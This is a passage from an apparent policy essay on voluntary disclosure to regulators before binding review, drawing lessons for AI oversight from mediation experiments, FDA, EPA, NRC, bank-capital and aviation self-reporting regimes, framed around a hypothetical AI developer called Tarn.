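Weak players were about twice as likely to admit their weakness to the computer as to an opponent, but pairs who used the computer reached agreement no more often. This was because, when half of the players were strong, the computer sometimes offered a strong player an even split without revealing whether the opponent was also strong. The strong player does better by accepting if the opponent is strong and by fighting if the opponent is weak. If every weak player is honest, the two choices are equally good on average, but if even a few pretend to be strong, fighting is better.

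Secrecy doesn't fully explain the improvement. When only a third of players were strong, a player could work out what the opponent had said from any split the computer recommended, yet honesty rose even more. The opponent couldn't use an admission of weakness to demand a larger share, because the rule had already fixed the offer. The rule also made bluffing risky. If both players claimed to be strong, the computer didn't mediate, and a weak player who bluffed against a truly strong one got nothing. If everyone else told the truth, a weak player could expect about 41 points from either honesty or bluffing.

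The computer's rule therefore resembled a use restriction combined with a penalty for lying more than a simple promise of confidentiality. The experiment shows that people are franker with a mediator who has no power over them than with an opponent. But the computer could never impose a split, so the experiment didn't test how frank people would be with a mediator who might later decide the outcome.

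### What confidentiality protects

Mediators commonly promise confidentiality, but the promise may cover less than the parties think. Reuben (2006) reports in *Confidentiality in Arbitration* that the drafters of the Uniform Mediation Act found that courts would enforce a private agreement not to tell outsiders what was said in mediation, but not an agreement to keep those statements out of evidence. The Act, a model law for US states, therefore created a privilege that allows mediation communications to be kept out of legal proceedings. Lu counts twelve states that have enacted it.

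Similarly, a promise not to publish Tarn's 12 failures would leave the reviewer free to use them. Preventing that would take a use restriction.

Stipanowich explains that the international model law on commercial mediation, drawn up by the UN trade-law body UNCITRAL, broadly prohibits the use of mediation communications as evidence in "arbitral, judicial or similar proceedings". It also stops a mediator from becoming the arbitrator in a range of situations, unless the parties have agreed otherwise.

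The US Administrative Dispute Resolution Act of 1996 is closer to Tarn's situation because it covers disputes involving federal agencies. Reuben describes a general rule against forcing anyone to reveal what the parties said, with potentially broad exceptions. One exception allows disclosure to "help establish a violation of law", probably the use a developer facing a regulator would fear most.

There is little evidence that such protections make people more candid. Stipanowich notes that much of the discussion of med-arb is theoretical. Pruitt offers weak evidence from Buffalo, where sessions typically began with a promise of confidentiality. People facing a complaint took more responsibility than the complainants and made more comments that damaged their own position, but they might have done so without the promise.

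### Officials are not mediators

A party in mediation often fears what its opponent will do with an admission, and the mediator can keep the admission from that opponent. Tarn faces no opposing party, so the risk comes from the public body it tells, or from another body with access to the same files. Under full carry-over, telling a government tester about a flaw may therefore be more like telling the opponent in Casella and colleagues' experiment than like telling the computer.

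The lack of an opponent also removes a check on dishonesty. In a contract dispute, the other side knows some of the facts and has good reason to contradict a false account. Officials who meet a developer alone have to detect false claims themselves, so "spin" may work better on them than on a mediator.

A mediator can treat almost any settlement as a success, but a regulator also has to care about the terms, because the public bears the risk. A high rate of agreement between developers and officials might only mean that neither side looked closely for problems. The findings on settlement are therefore weaker evidence for AI regulation than the findings on candour.

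Those aims make it harder for officials to keep a promise not to use information. If Tarn tells them about a jailbreak, they do nothing and somebody then exploits it, the public will blame them. Casella and colleagues' computer mediator couldn't break its rule, whereas the human mediators had announced no rule and heard fewer admissions. They were also untrained, so the missing rule may not be the only reason for the difference, but the result fits the idea that candour depends on whether people can predict how the recipient will use what they say.

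Developers also return to the regulator with each new model, whereas the players in that experiment met a new, randomly chosen partner every round. Employers and unions are a closer match because they bargain again whenever a contract expires. Repeated dealings create the ratchet effect, but they also let officials compare a developer's early reports with what later reviews find. Developers will see how officials treat the first company to report something serious. If that company fares as badly as the subcontractor did, the others will probably have their lawyers read every later report before sending it.

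## Evidence from regulators that consult before they decide

Drug companies had the same worry about early reports two decades ago, when they began testing how genes affect patients' responses to medicines. These tests, part of a field called pharmacogenomics, could show that a drug worked for only some patients or was riskier for others. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug can go on sale, wanted to see early results so its scientists could learn to interpret them. Many companies expected the agency to use the results against their drugs.

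The FDA responded by promising to restrict how it used the information and to separate its staff in some way. Regulators of engineered foods, nanomaterials and nuclear reactors also invited early information but made no comparable promise. Their power to punish silence ranged from almost none to refusing a licence.

### Genetic data the FDA promised not to use

FDA's *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2005), the guidance for the programme, describes companies' fears that the agency might demand new studies because of preliminary findings, or approve a drug for a narrower group of patients. The agency had heard that companies were reluctant even to begin genetic testing during the regulated phases of drug development. According to Pink Sheet's *A Milestone Moment For Pharmacogenomics*, most large drug companies at the time saw the field as very risky because it could shrink the market for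 a drug. So some companies were apparently avoiding these tests, much as Tarn considered cancelling its experiment.

The guidance sorted results by how well scientists understood them. Companies had to submit results from established tests, such as those for inherited differences in the enzymes that break down drugs. They also had to submit any result they used to design a safety trial or support a claim about the drug. Submitting exploratory results was voluntary, and the FDA promised not to use them in regulatory decisions about the drug. A new Interdisciplinary Pharmacogenomic Review Group, drawn from several FDA centres, would review them.

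The protection had gaps. The promise appeared in guidance, which doesn't legally bind the agency. A drug's reviewers could consult the group when an application contained genetic data, and so might take advice from people who had read the company's voluntary submission. The reviewers could also request any genetic information they considered relevant while the drug was in trials. And if new evidence made a volunteered result subject to the reporting rules, the company had to submit it again through the ordinary channel, where reviewers could use it.

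Suppose a company volunteers an early sign that patients with a certain gene variant suffer more liver damage. The reviewers can't act on it. If later studies confirm the link, the company must report it and the reviewers can restrict the drug. The company has lost little by volunteering, since it would have had to report the confirmed link anyway. The limit on what reviewers could act on protected companies from decisions based on weak evidence, which was most of what they had said they feared, but it did not keep proven dangers out of the review.

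A company that voluntarily submitted data got an informal meeting with the FDA's experts and their assessment of its work. The FDA asked for enough detail to repeat the analysis and estimated that a submission took about 50 hours to prepare, which is little work for a drug company. But BIO, the biotechnology trade group, complained that the draft guidance did not make clear how much raw data a voluntary submission needed.

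Few companies took up the offer. The FDA had a target of 20 submissions a year but received only a little over 50 in total between 2003 and 2023. FDA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2017) records three submissions in 2013 and none afterwards. Companies made more submissions in the early years, and the agency at one point expected to reach its annual target for the first time. In Pink Sheet's *Comfort Level Rising With Voluntary Genomic Data Submission*, an FDA official said three years into the programme that companies had become more comfortable with the agency's ability to keep voluntary data apart from regulatory action. The official was not a neutral source, but it is plausible that companies waited to see whether the FDA would keep its word.

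Fear of carry-over poorly explains the later decline. Pink Sheet reports that by then the industry had come to see genetic testing as an opportunity, and the FDA had opened other routes for discussing it. The agency's advice was probably also less useful to companies that now had years of experience. In terms of Tarn's example, the drawbacks of disclosing may have stayed small while the benefits shrank.

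Nobody counted the exploratory studies the companies ran, so we don't know how much they left out. For each drug, however, an application for approval had to include at least a synopsis of exploratory genetic studies, even if the company kept the detailed data to itself. Reviewers could therefore learn that a company had run a test without seeing the full results, which made it riskier for the company not to disclose the test voluntarily.

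In March 2023 the FDA proposed new guidance, *Pharmacogenomic Data Submissions* (2023), that would drop the voluntary programme. Schneider (2023), in *Pharmacogenomic data guidance*, reports that Pfizer and an industry working group objected that companies would have to submit many more studies. The working group warned that companies might stop running exploratory studies on data from their clinical trials. The models of testing under a duty to disclose predict this response, although the group had an obvious interest in giving the warning. The guidance was still a draft in June 2026, so the warning remains untested.

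### Engineered foods and requests without force

In 1992 the FDA adopted a policy of presuming that genetically engineered crops were generally as safe as conventional ones, so developers needed no approval to sell them. If a crop might be harmful, the FDA could still require approval by treating it as a food additive.

Developers could consult the agency before going to market. Gurian-Sherman describes the procedure in *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, a 2003 report for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a US consumer group. A developer discussed with officials how to assess the crop, then sent in a summary of its own safety assessment, covering matters such as toxicity, allergies and nutritional content. An official wrote a memo for the file. The agency then wrote to say that it had no further questions and to remind the developer of its responsibility for the food's safety.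 The agency that ran the consultations also had the power to require approval, and the procedure did not limit how the agency could use what it learned.

The FDA completed 53 consultations between 1994 and 2001. Gurian-Sherman, who had reviewed engineered plants for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), obtained the files on 14 of them, which he chose to cover a range of crops, genes, companies and years. The FDA had asked for more information in six of the 14, and the developer did not supply it in three of those.

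All three cases concerned corn engineered to resist insects. In one, officials asked Monsanto about the composition of the leaves and stalks that cattle would eat. Monsanto had no data on this for one of its two varieties, and the FDA's closing letter for that variety covered only the grain. In another, officials said that nutritional data on the leaves and stalks would be "helpful". The developer sent the protein content and argued that any other nutritional change would have shown up in how the crop grew. In the third, officials suggested adding minimum and maximum values to the composition figures, and the developer replied that this wouldn't significantly improve them.

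Gurian-Sherman says in a heading that developers "ignored" the requests, which is too strong, since all three replied. The cases also differ in how much they resemble withholding. The developer that declined to add minimum and maximum values probably had them, because it had already measured the crop, whereas Monsanto had never made the measurement. The requests were also mild, and concerned details that the FDA evidently didn't think worth pursuing.

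Still, the FDA had noticed exactly what data were missing and didn't get them. A higher chance of detection wouldn't have helped, because the developers weren't hiding the omission. They could leave the data out because the agency could compel them only by treating the crop as a food additive, a drastic response to a missing table about cattle feed. Crops engineered to produce pesticides needed EPA approval, and the EPA often did require extra data. That contrast supports Gurian-Sherman's case for stronger powers, but it doesn't show what companies would volunteer.

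The best rival explanation is that the missing data didn't matter. Gurian-Sherman thought that the engineered crops then on sale appeared safe. But the data would have been cheap to provide, he argues, and the FDA wasn't well placed to judge which data it could do without. It received summaries instead of full data, and in three of the 14 files he found obvious errors that officials had missed. *Science, Law, and Politics in FDA's Genetically Engineered Foods Policy* (Pelletier, 2005) found that researchers had done little work on the unintended changes that engineering might cause, so officials had little independent evidence to rely on.

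In 2001 the FDA proposed requiring developers to notify it before selling a new engineered crop and giving the public access to their summaries. This would have caught any developer that skipped the consultation, but according to Gurian-Sherman it would not have fundamentally changed the safety review. An official who wanted the missing cattle-feed data would still have had to request it without the power to require it. The FDA had not adopted the proposal when he wrote in 2003.

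### Nanomaterials and the rules that might follow

Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of billionths of a metre, where chemicals can behave differently than they usually do. In the mid-2000s, companies were already selling products that contained nanomaterials, but governments didn't know enough about the risks to write rules, so Britain and the United States asked companies for help.

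The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) opened the British scheme in September 2006 and planned to run it for two years. Defra asked manufacturers, users and importers to describe their materials and report what they knew about the hazards. Defra (2009) describes the purpose as building evidence for a better-informed debate about "appropriate controls". A company deciding whether to take part could therefore see that its data might help to justify regulating it.

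Chemistry World's *UK Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs launches voluntary reporting scheme* quotes the responsible minister, Lord Rooker, calling it "critical" that as many organisations as possible take part. Bergeson (2007), in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, counted only six submissions after about seven months, four from companies and two from academics. Defra expected more, but the total had reached only nine by May 2008 and finished at about 11. Bergeson & Campbell's *DEFRA Posts Fifth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme* says that Defra rewrote its guidance to make the scheme's aims clearer. Bergeson (2008), in *DEFRA Posts Sixth Quarterly Report on the Voluntary Reporting Scheme*, reports that Defra then paid for a telephone survey of companies and researchers. Defra may have taken both steps because it suspected that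 companies didn't understand what it wanted, which is perhaps a better explanation for the low participation than fear of regulation. At the launch, edie's *Defra seeks to clear up tiny problem* raised another possibility, that organisations might want to protect research they had paid a lot for.

The EPA's Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which opened in January 2008, did better. Companies reported what they already knew about their materials under its Basic Program and agreed to help produce new test data under its In-Depth Program. The EPA contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and set a six-month deadline for the first reports. According to the EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009), 16 companies and associations met the deadline, and 29 had reported on 123 materials by December 2008. Only four companies joined the In-Depth Program.

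Unusually, the agency then estimated what it had not received. It compared the submissions with a supplier database and an inventory of consumer products, and concluded that companies had left out about 90 per cent of the nanomaterials likely to be on sale. The figure is rough because the databases included foreign suppliers and materials sold only for research, and the EPA had to guess which entries were commercial. When it grouped the materials by their underlying chemical, the gap was smaller but still large, with only 28 of 91 commercially relevant chemicals appearing in the submissions. Without the comparison, the 123 materials submitted might have looked like a good result, and the EPA did call the programme successful at that point.

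In their reports, companies generally described their materials, uses and precautions, but very few sent studies of toxicity or of what happens to a material in the environment. They may have been hiding bad results, but it is at least as likely that they had no results, because nobody had made them do the tests. The EPA took the weak response to the In-Depth Program as a sign that most companies weren't inclined to test voluntarily. Companies might have avoided testing because they feared what they would find, or because they didn't want to pay for tests that would also benefit their competitors.

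The American programme also provides the clearest example of carry-over among these cases. US law requires a company to notify the EPA before it manufactures a new chemical, and some nanomaterials count as new chemicals even when they consist of a familiar element such as carbon. The EPA lists among its successes that it identified several companies that needed to file notices for carbon nanotubes and fullerenes (tiny tubes and cages of carbon atoms) and followed up with them. Those companies may not have been the ones that volunteered the information. But a lawyer at another company would have had good reason to check that company's notices before it joined, even though the EPA's separate Audit Policy reduces penalties for some violations that companies report themselves.

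The threat of mandatory rules didn't bring in many reports, perhaps because the rules were so distant. In January 2009 the EPA announced that it would consider compulsory reporting and testing to fill the gaps, but it didn't adopt a compulsory reporting rule until January 2017. A company that stayed silent in 2008 could wait almost nine years before that rule required anything of it. Developers deciding whether to disclose a model's flaws will also ask how soon the binding review will arrive, and a developer that replaces its models every few months may give almost no weight to a review several years away.

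### A nuclear regulator that can refuse

A company needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to build a nuclear reactor in the United States, and it can talk to the NRC's staff before it applies. The company must show that its design is safe, so gaps in its evidence count against it. The NRC therefore resembles the suspicious reviewer in the theory of unravelling.

Oklo, a California company, wanted to build a small reactor called Aurora at the Idaho National Laboratory. Before applying in March 2020, it met the regulator's staff to discuss subjects including the reactor core, risk analysis, security and radiation protection. It also took part in a trial of a new industry method for deciding which accidents a design must withstand and which equipment counts as essential to safety.

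The application used a different method. Oklo identified what it considered the worst credible accident and argued that Aurora needed no safety-grade equipment to control the nuclear reaction, remove heat or contain radioactive material. In *Oklo Inc* (2022), the letter denying the application, the NRC explains that Oklo never gave enough technical detail to show how it had reached those conclusions.

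The NRC staff gave Oklo many chances to supply the missing information. They created a two-step review instead of rejecting the incomplete application at the start, and set aside five months to settle four basic questions before the full examination. They held public meetings, sent written questions and inspected internal documents. Two of the four questions were still open in November 2020. Oklo asked for a pause the next month, and in July 2021 it submitted two general reports on its methods, which the staff found too conceptual to review. It submitted revised versions in October, but the staff thought they added nothing of substance. The NRC denied the application in January 2022 for failure to supply information. It made no finding on whether the design was safe and left Oklo free to apply again.

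The NRC's letter lists early meetings with Oklo on a broad range of topics, so its heading calling those discussions "very limited" is less convincing than its specific complaints. The NRC says Oklo discussed little about the two questions that later mattered most, didn't build the staff's feedback into its application, and changed the design after the meetings, which made some of the earlier discussion irrelevant. An AI developer could similarly make early testing less relevant, without intending to deceive, by continuing to train a model after government testers have seen an early version.

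The records of the early meetings carried over in full, and the NRC cites them in its letter as evidence that Oklo hadn't made good use of the meetings. But it denied the application because of what Oklo had left out. The letter contains no sign that an early admission hurt the company, so carry-over would have been the wrong main concern for Oklo's lawyers.

Oklo also probably wasn't withholding anything. The NRC staff examined its internal documents on the accident analysis and still didn't find what they needed, which suggests that the detailed analysis may not have existed. Oklo replied that its application was the first the agency had accepted for an advanced plant, so everyone had new things to learn (World Nuclear News, *NRC denies Oklo licence application*). On that account, the problem was an unfamiliar kind of reactor and a disagreement about how much proof it required. But the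 NRC (2022) cited almost 22 months of requests, audits and meetings, after which Oklo must at least have known what the staff wanted.

A strong review therefore didn't guarantee useful early disclosure, but it ensured that missing information had a consequence. The FDA could not ensure this for Monsanto's cattle feed.

### Comparing the cases

The nanomaterial schemes have separate rows below because their results and the powers behind them differed.

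| Case | Carry-over | Strength of the later review | Observed disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA, genetic data on drugs | Limited by a promise and a separate review group | Strong: no sale without approval | Just over 50 submissions in about 20 years |
| FDA, engineered foods | Unrestricted | Weak: approval needed only if the FDA treats the crop as a food additive | 53 consultations in eight years; data requests unmet in 3 of 14 files examined |
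| Defra, nanomaterials | Data meant to inform future controls | None yet | About 11 submissions in two years |
| EPA, nanomaterials | Data meant to inform future rules; the EPA also pursued missing notices | Moderate for new chemicals, distant for the rest | 29 companies and associations, 123 materials, little on hazards |
| NRC, Oklo's reactor | Unrestricted | Very strong: no licence without the information | Meetings on many topics, too little on two central questions |

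The engineered food programme attracted more submissions than the genetic data programme. If fear of carry-over were the main influence on disclosure, the genetic data programme should have attracted the most, and engineered foods far fewer. But the totals aren't really comparable, because a food developer that finished a consultation got a letter it could presumably show to customers, while a drug company got advice. The number of products that could have entered each programme also differed, and only the EPA tried to estimate it.

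These cases can't isolate the effect of a later review on disclosure, because none of them shows the same companies with and without one. Regulators with strong powers also tend to deal with dangerous products, experienced applicants and large legal departments, any of which could affect what companies disclose. The cases are also not a random sample. People write reports about the Oklo application because it failed, and they have much less to write about when a company answers every question early.

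These cases can rule out some simple claims. A promise not to use information does not by itself persuade many companies to volunteer it, as the genetic data programme shows. A regulator with the power to refuse a product can still receive poor information beforehand, as the NRC did. Spotting a gap in the information is not enough to get it filled if the company loses nothing by leaving it open.

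These cases give some reason to worry more that companies lose little by disclosing nothing than that they fear what they volunteer will be used in the mandatory review. Good evidence of that fear exists only for genetic data, where companies told the FDA about it. There is evidence that companies lost little by disclosing nothing in the case of engineered foods and in both nanomaterial schemes. The cases are too few and too different to settle the matter, but someone designing a two-stage regime for AI would be unwise to focus only on protecting what developers volunteer and ignore what happens to developers that volunteer nothing.

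The FDA may provide a better test if it adopts its 2023 draft. Researchers could then count the exploratory genetic studies that drug companies ran before and after the change, to see whether the companies do stop running them.

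## Self-reporting when the report can be held against the firm

The drug companies worried about what the FDA might do with preliminary results. A company that reports its own violation has more to fear, because the report may contain most of the evidence against it and goes to the authority that can penalise it. Polluters, banks and pilots all self-report in this way, and researchers have checked some of their reports against other evidence.

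### Why a discount need not weaken deterrence

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show that a lower penalty for firms that confess need not make violations more attractive. Suppose inspectors visit one factory in ten and fine it 1,000 if it has dumped waste. An owner who dumps waste and says nothing expects to pay 100. If the authority offers to settle for 100 with anyone who confesses, confessing costs no more than silence. An owner deciding whether to dump still faces an expected cost of 100, so deterrence is unchanged.

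The authority gains because it no longer has to inspect the factories of firms that confess. Firms that dislike risk also gain, because they pay a known sum instead of risking an inspection.

The discount needed depends on how likely the firm is to be caught. If the chance is one in ten, the authority must take 90 per cent off the fine, but if it is eight in ten, 20 per cent is enough. Kaplow and Shavell think real discounts are often too small, given how many violators escape detection.

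Tarn's delay works in much the same way. When the reviewer had a 0.8 chance of finding problem A, Tarn's expected loss was 40 if it stayed silent and 45 if it disclosed the problem. Cutting the delay for reported problems from 40 to 35 would have made the two losses equal. If the reviewer had only a 0.3 chance of finding the problem, the delay would have to fall to 10 for them to be equal.

Even with a good scheme, some people won't report. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that some underestimate the chance or size of the penalty, while others know that their violation would be unusually hard to find. The second group matters more for AI. If a regulator sets one discount for everybody, based on the average chance of detection, developers will report the flaws it was most likely to find anyway and keep quiet about the others.

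### Firms that would rather not look

Kaplow and Shavell assume that a violator knows what it has done, but large companies often don't. During a costly environmental review, the Coors brewery in Colorado discovered that beer spilled in manufacturing was giving off illegal amounts of ethanol vapour. The state then sought more than $1 million in fines based on the company's own disclosure. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2000), in *Environmental Self-Auditing*, use the case to explain why a firm might prefer not to investigate itself. An audit leaves documents that a court can demand and gives employees something to leak, so it raises the chance of a penalty even if the firm never reports anything. In the models of testing under a duty to disclose, by contrast, the duty itself deterred sellers from testing.

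Suppose a violation does harm worth 30 and the regulator has a 30 per cent chance of catching a firm that has audited itself. A fine of 100 makes that firm's expected penalty equal to the harm. If the regulator has only a 15 per cent chance of catching a firm that hasn't audited itself, that firm's expected penalty is 15. An audit that finds a violation too expensive to fix therefore doubles the firm's expected fine. The firm also gains too little from finding violations it could fix, because its expected fine without the audit was only half the harm.

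Raising the fine for everyone doesn't close the gap. Pfaff and Sanchirico propose charging less when the regulator found the violation with the help of the firm's own audit. In their example, regulators catch 30 per cent of firms that audited and 15 per cent of those that didn't, and a revealing document helps in 70 per cent of the first group's cases but only 20 per cent of the second's. Fines of one and a third times the harm with a document, and eight times the harm without one, make the expected fine equal the harm for both groups. (The article's prose puts the lower fine at one-third of the harm, but the sums balance only at one and a third.)

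They also consider a discount for firms that disclose, which can restore the incentive to look for violations if the regulator can verify the disclosures. They worry that a firm might confess to lesser violations, hoping to keep inspectors away from the serious ones.

### What companies told the EPA

The EPA has offered such a discount since December 1995. Its Audit Policy divides a fine into two parts. One takes back whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the other, the "gravity" part, punishes the violation. The EPA waives the whole gravity part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, reported it within 21 days (originally 10), fixed it within 60 days and took steps to prevent it from happening again. A company that meets the other conditions but found the violation some other way gets 75 per cent off the gravity part. The discount isn't available for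 repeated violations or for those that caused or might cause serious harm. The policy is only guidance, so a company can't enforce it against the agency.

By October 1999 about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities, and the EPA called use of the policy widespread. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, looked at what the disclosures contained. An EPA newsletter had highlighted 600 violations, but 511 of them came from one telephone company, GTE, which had failed to notify the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid.

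GTE's case was typical of disclosures under the Audit Policy. Pfaff and Sanchirico coded 137 Audit Policy cases from 1994 to 1999, containing about 3,400 violations, and compared them with cases the EPA brought through ordinary enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5 per cent of the violations that companies disclosed, but 17 per cent of those the EPA found on its own. The average fine per violation, before any discount, was $5,674 in the Audit Policy cases and $17,800 in the EPA's ordinary administrative cases.

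The comparison has weaknesses. The researchers used their judgement to classify the disclosed violations, about half of the ordinary cases had no recorded fine, and three very large cases supplied more than two-fifths of the disclosed violations. The EPA's own cases also reflect what its inspectors looked for, which may differ from what companies were doing wrong. Still, these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as 91.5 versus 17 per cent.

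The structure of the discount may explain much of it. A company that confesses still repays what it saved, so whatever the size of the fine, confessing is worthwhile only if the gravity part's share of it exceeds the chance of escaping detection. For GTE's batteries the gravity part was $2.38 million, or 98 per cent of the total, so confessing was worthwhile if the chance of detection was above about 2 per cent. A factory that has put off buying pollution equipment may have saved a great deal. If those savings make up half its fine, confessing is worthwhile only if it has at least an even chance of being caught.

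Pfaff and Sanchirico offer other explanations that their data can't distinguish between. Missing paperwork is probably easier to find than a leaking valve. Admitting to an illegal discharge can help private parties sue the company, whereas admitting to a reporting failure that has been corrected generally can't. Some companies may have reported minor violations to distract inspectors, although discussions with EPA staff about this were inconclusive. The policy also excluded serious harm, which presumably had some effect because it removed the discount from many of the violations that regulators most wanted to hear about.

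A company can audit itself, find a serious leak, repair it and tell nobody. That would be a success for self-auditing, but it would never appear in the EPA's records. For a regulator trying to learn about a new technology, it would be only a partial success, because other companies might have the same leak.

### Inspections and what follows a confession

If firms report their own violations because they fear being caught, they should report more after a recent inspection. Short and Toffel (2008), in *Coerced Confessions*, tested this with data on facilities covered by the Audit Policy. An earlier version of the study, *Turning Themselves In*, found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced an inspection or enforcement action, or if the EPA had singled them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities were also more likely to disclose. *Consequences of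 Environmental Self-Policing*, a separate study of hazardous-waste sites, also found more disclosure from frequently inspected facilities.

These results support the view that a credible later review encourages disclosure, but they don't prove it. Inspectors tend to visit facilities where they expect trouble, and those facilities have more to report. A facility may also disclose what it thinks the inspector has already noticed, in which case the regulator learns little.

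Disclosure seems to reduce scrutiny somewhat. The hazardous-waste study found that facilities that reported themselves faced fewer inspections afterwards, which could give firms the strategic reason to confess that Pfaff and Sanchirico suspected. Whether facilities deserve the lighter scrutiny depends on how they behave. Toffel and Short (2011) found in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* that firms that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance, while regulators shifted enforcement effort away from them.

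In an earlier working paper from the same project, Toffel and Short (2008) measured accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution at facilities covered by the Clean Air Act. Such events became less common at facilities that had committed to self-policing. But when the researchers divided facilities by their past records, they found evidence of this improvement only at those with clean records. Regulators significantly reduced their scrutiny only of the clean group, which suggests that they recognised the difference.

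Facilities chose whether to disclose, so some may already have been improving under a new manager or with a larger safety budget. In that case, disclosing was a sign of better management and did not cause it. A regulator can still use disclosure to decide where to send inspectors, as long as badly managed companies don't learn to disclose just to look well managed.

Short also examined what happens after firms promise to regulate themselves. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Virtue or Else*, she concluded from hundreds of industrial facilities that watching firms works better than warning them. This finding is a problem for a regulator that rewards candour with fewer visits.

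### State laws that protect audits

After cases like Coors's, American states began passing laws to protect companies that audit themselves. An audit privilege keeps a company's audit documents out of court, and an immunity law spares the company some or all penalties for violations that it reports and corrects. Oregon passed the first privilege law in 1993, before the EPA offered its discount. By August 2001, according to an EPA list that Pfaff and Sanchirico reproduce, 20 states had both protections, five had only a privilege and one had only immunity. The EPA objected to "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states whose laws went too far.

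Immunity and privilege seem to have different effects. *Turning Themselves In* reports some evidence that immunity made facilities more likely to disclose violations to the EPA, but none that privilege did. But Guerrero and Innes, who followed industries in each state from 1989 to 2003, found that privilege laws tended to reduce toxic pollution and the number of government inspections.

Both findings can be right. A company whose audit documents are kept out of court has less reason to avoid looking for problems, and it can fix what it finds without telling anyone. Privilege would then help with the problem Coors faced but do little for an official who wants to know about the leak. An AI developer with similar protection might run the experiment Tarn considered cancelling and still keep the result to itself.

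Guerrero and Innes also found that limited immunity tended to reduce pollution and inspections, as privilege did, while sweeping immunity increased both. They attribute the increase to companies having less reason to prevent pollution when confessing would remove the penalty. This fits Kaplow and Shavell's theory, in which a violator who confesses still pays roughly the fine it would have expected to pay by staying silent. The result is only suggestive, because the states that passed generous laws may have differed from the others in ways that also affected pollution.

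### Banks that set their own requirements

Large banks estimate how risky their own loans and trades are, and regulators use those estimates to decide how much capital each bank must hold. Capital is money from shareholders that can absorb losses, and banks usually regard it as expensive. A bank that reports less risk can hold less capital. Reporting is compulsory, so the evidence from banks is about how accurately firms report, not whether they volunteer information.

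In *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017) compared banks' trading losses with the risk figures the banks had reported. Each bank reports a figure that its daily loss should exceed on only about one day in a hundred. If losses exceed it more often, the bank has probably set the figure too low. They found that when a bank's capital fell, its losses exceeded the reported figure substantially more often in the next quarter. This pattern was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress.

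Turbulent markets could produce the same pattern without any dishonesty, because they reduce a bank's capital and also make its forecasts less accurate. To separate the two explanations, the researchers used a threshold in the international rules. A bank's capital charge increases once its losses have exceeded its own risk estimate too many times in a year, so the benefit of under-reporting changes abruptly around that point. The banks' behaviour changed there too, which market turbulence does not easily explain.

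Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared estimates of default risk from banks that shared the same large loans. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, even for the same borrower. Across a whole portfolio, the difference in estimated default rates was as large as one percentage point, enough to improve a bank's main capital ratio by as much as a third. The bias was greater for loans that were larger, riskier or harder for outsiders to judge.

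Neither study can show what the banks privately believed. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) comes closer, using records of individual loans from Germany, where new rules allowed some banks to base capital requirements on their own models. In an earlier working-paper version, the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Yet the banks charged higher interest on loans made under their own models, which suggests that they knew those loans were riskier than they had told the regulator.

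The banks reported on time and in the right form, so a regulator who only counted submissions would not have noticed the bias. Each study found it only by comparing the reports with later losses, another bank's opinion of the same borrower or the price of the loan. The banks were also reporting a continuous number, which they could shade, whereas GTE either had or hadn't filed a form about its batteries. A developer's estimate of how much its model would help a novice make a weapon is more like the banks' numbers, because it depends on many judgements, and the developer could tilt each one slightly in its own favour without stating anything plainly false.

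### Confidential reports from pilots

American aviation offers an example of a regulator giving up some of its ability to punish. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme to collect reports of mistakes and near-misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that licensed them and could suspend them, so in 1976 the space agency NASA took over the reports. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and it has received well over a million reports.

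A pilot who files a report with NASA gets two protections. FAA rules prevent the agency from using the report itself in enforcement, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the violation from another source, it can still pursue the case and keep a finding of violation on the pilot's record, but it will normally waive the penalty if the pilot filed within ten days. To qualify for the waiver, the pilot must also have had no violation in the previous five years, and the current one must have been inadvertent and not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.

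In the terms used for AI, the first protection is a use restriction backed by staff separation, since NASA has no power over pilots' licences. The second, the waiver, resembles the EPA's discount. A pilot who thinks air traffic control has recorded a mistake has a strong reason to file quickly. This probably explains part of the programme's popularity, and it suggests that radar and confidentiality together encourage reporting. A pilot who flew through the wrong airspace unobserved gains much less from the waiver.

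Airlines run a second scheme, the Aviation Safety Action Program. An employee's report goes to a committee with members from the airline, the FAA and usually the employee's union. If the committee accepts the report, it recommends training or other corrections instead of a penalty. It must reject reports that involve crime, alcohol or drugs, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety. Many accepted reports describe events that the FAA would not otherwise have learned about.

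The evaluations are less impressive than the number of reports. NASA warns that the reports it receives can't show how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to send. The Transportation Department's Inspector General (2009) found in *FAA Is Not Realizing the Full Benefits of the Aviation Safety Action Program* that unclear guidance had led to inconsistent use of the airline scheme and left room for abuse. The FAA was also doing too little to look for national trends in the reports, one of the main reasons for collecting them.

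Unlike AI companies, pilots share the danger they report, because they are aboard the aircraft, and they reveal no commercial secrets when they admit a mistake. An engineer at an AI company might resemble a pilot more than the company does.

### Trivial reports and sheltered offenders

Critics of leniency say it attracts reports nobody needs and protects the people who least deserve it. The EPA's paperwork cases support the first complaint. The agency now has an online portal that processes disclosures automatically, which it says lets businesses quickly resolve some of their more routine ones. This makes trivial reports easier to handle, but it may do nothing to attract serious ones.

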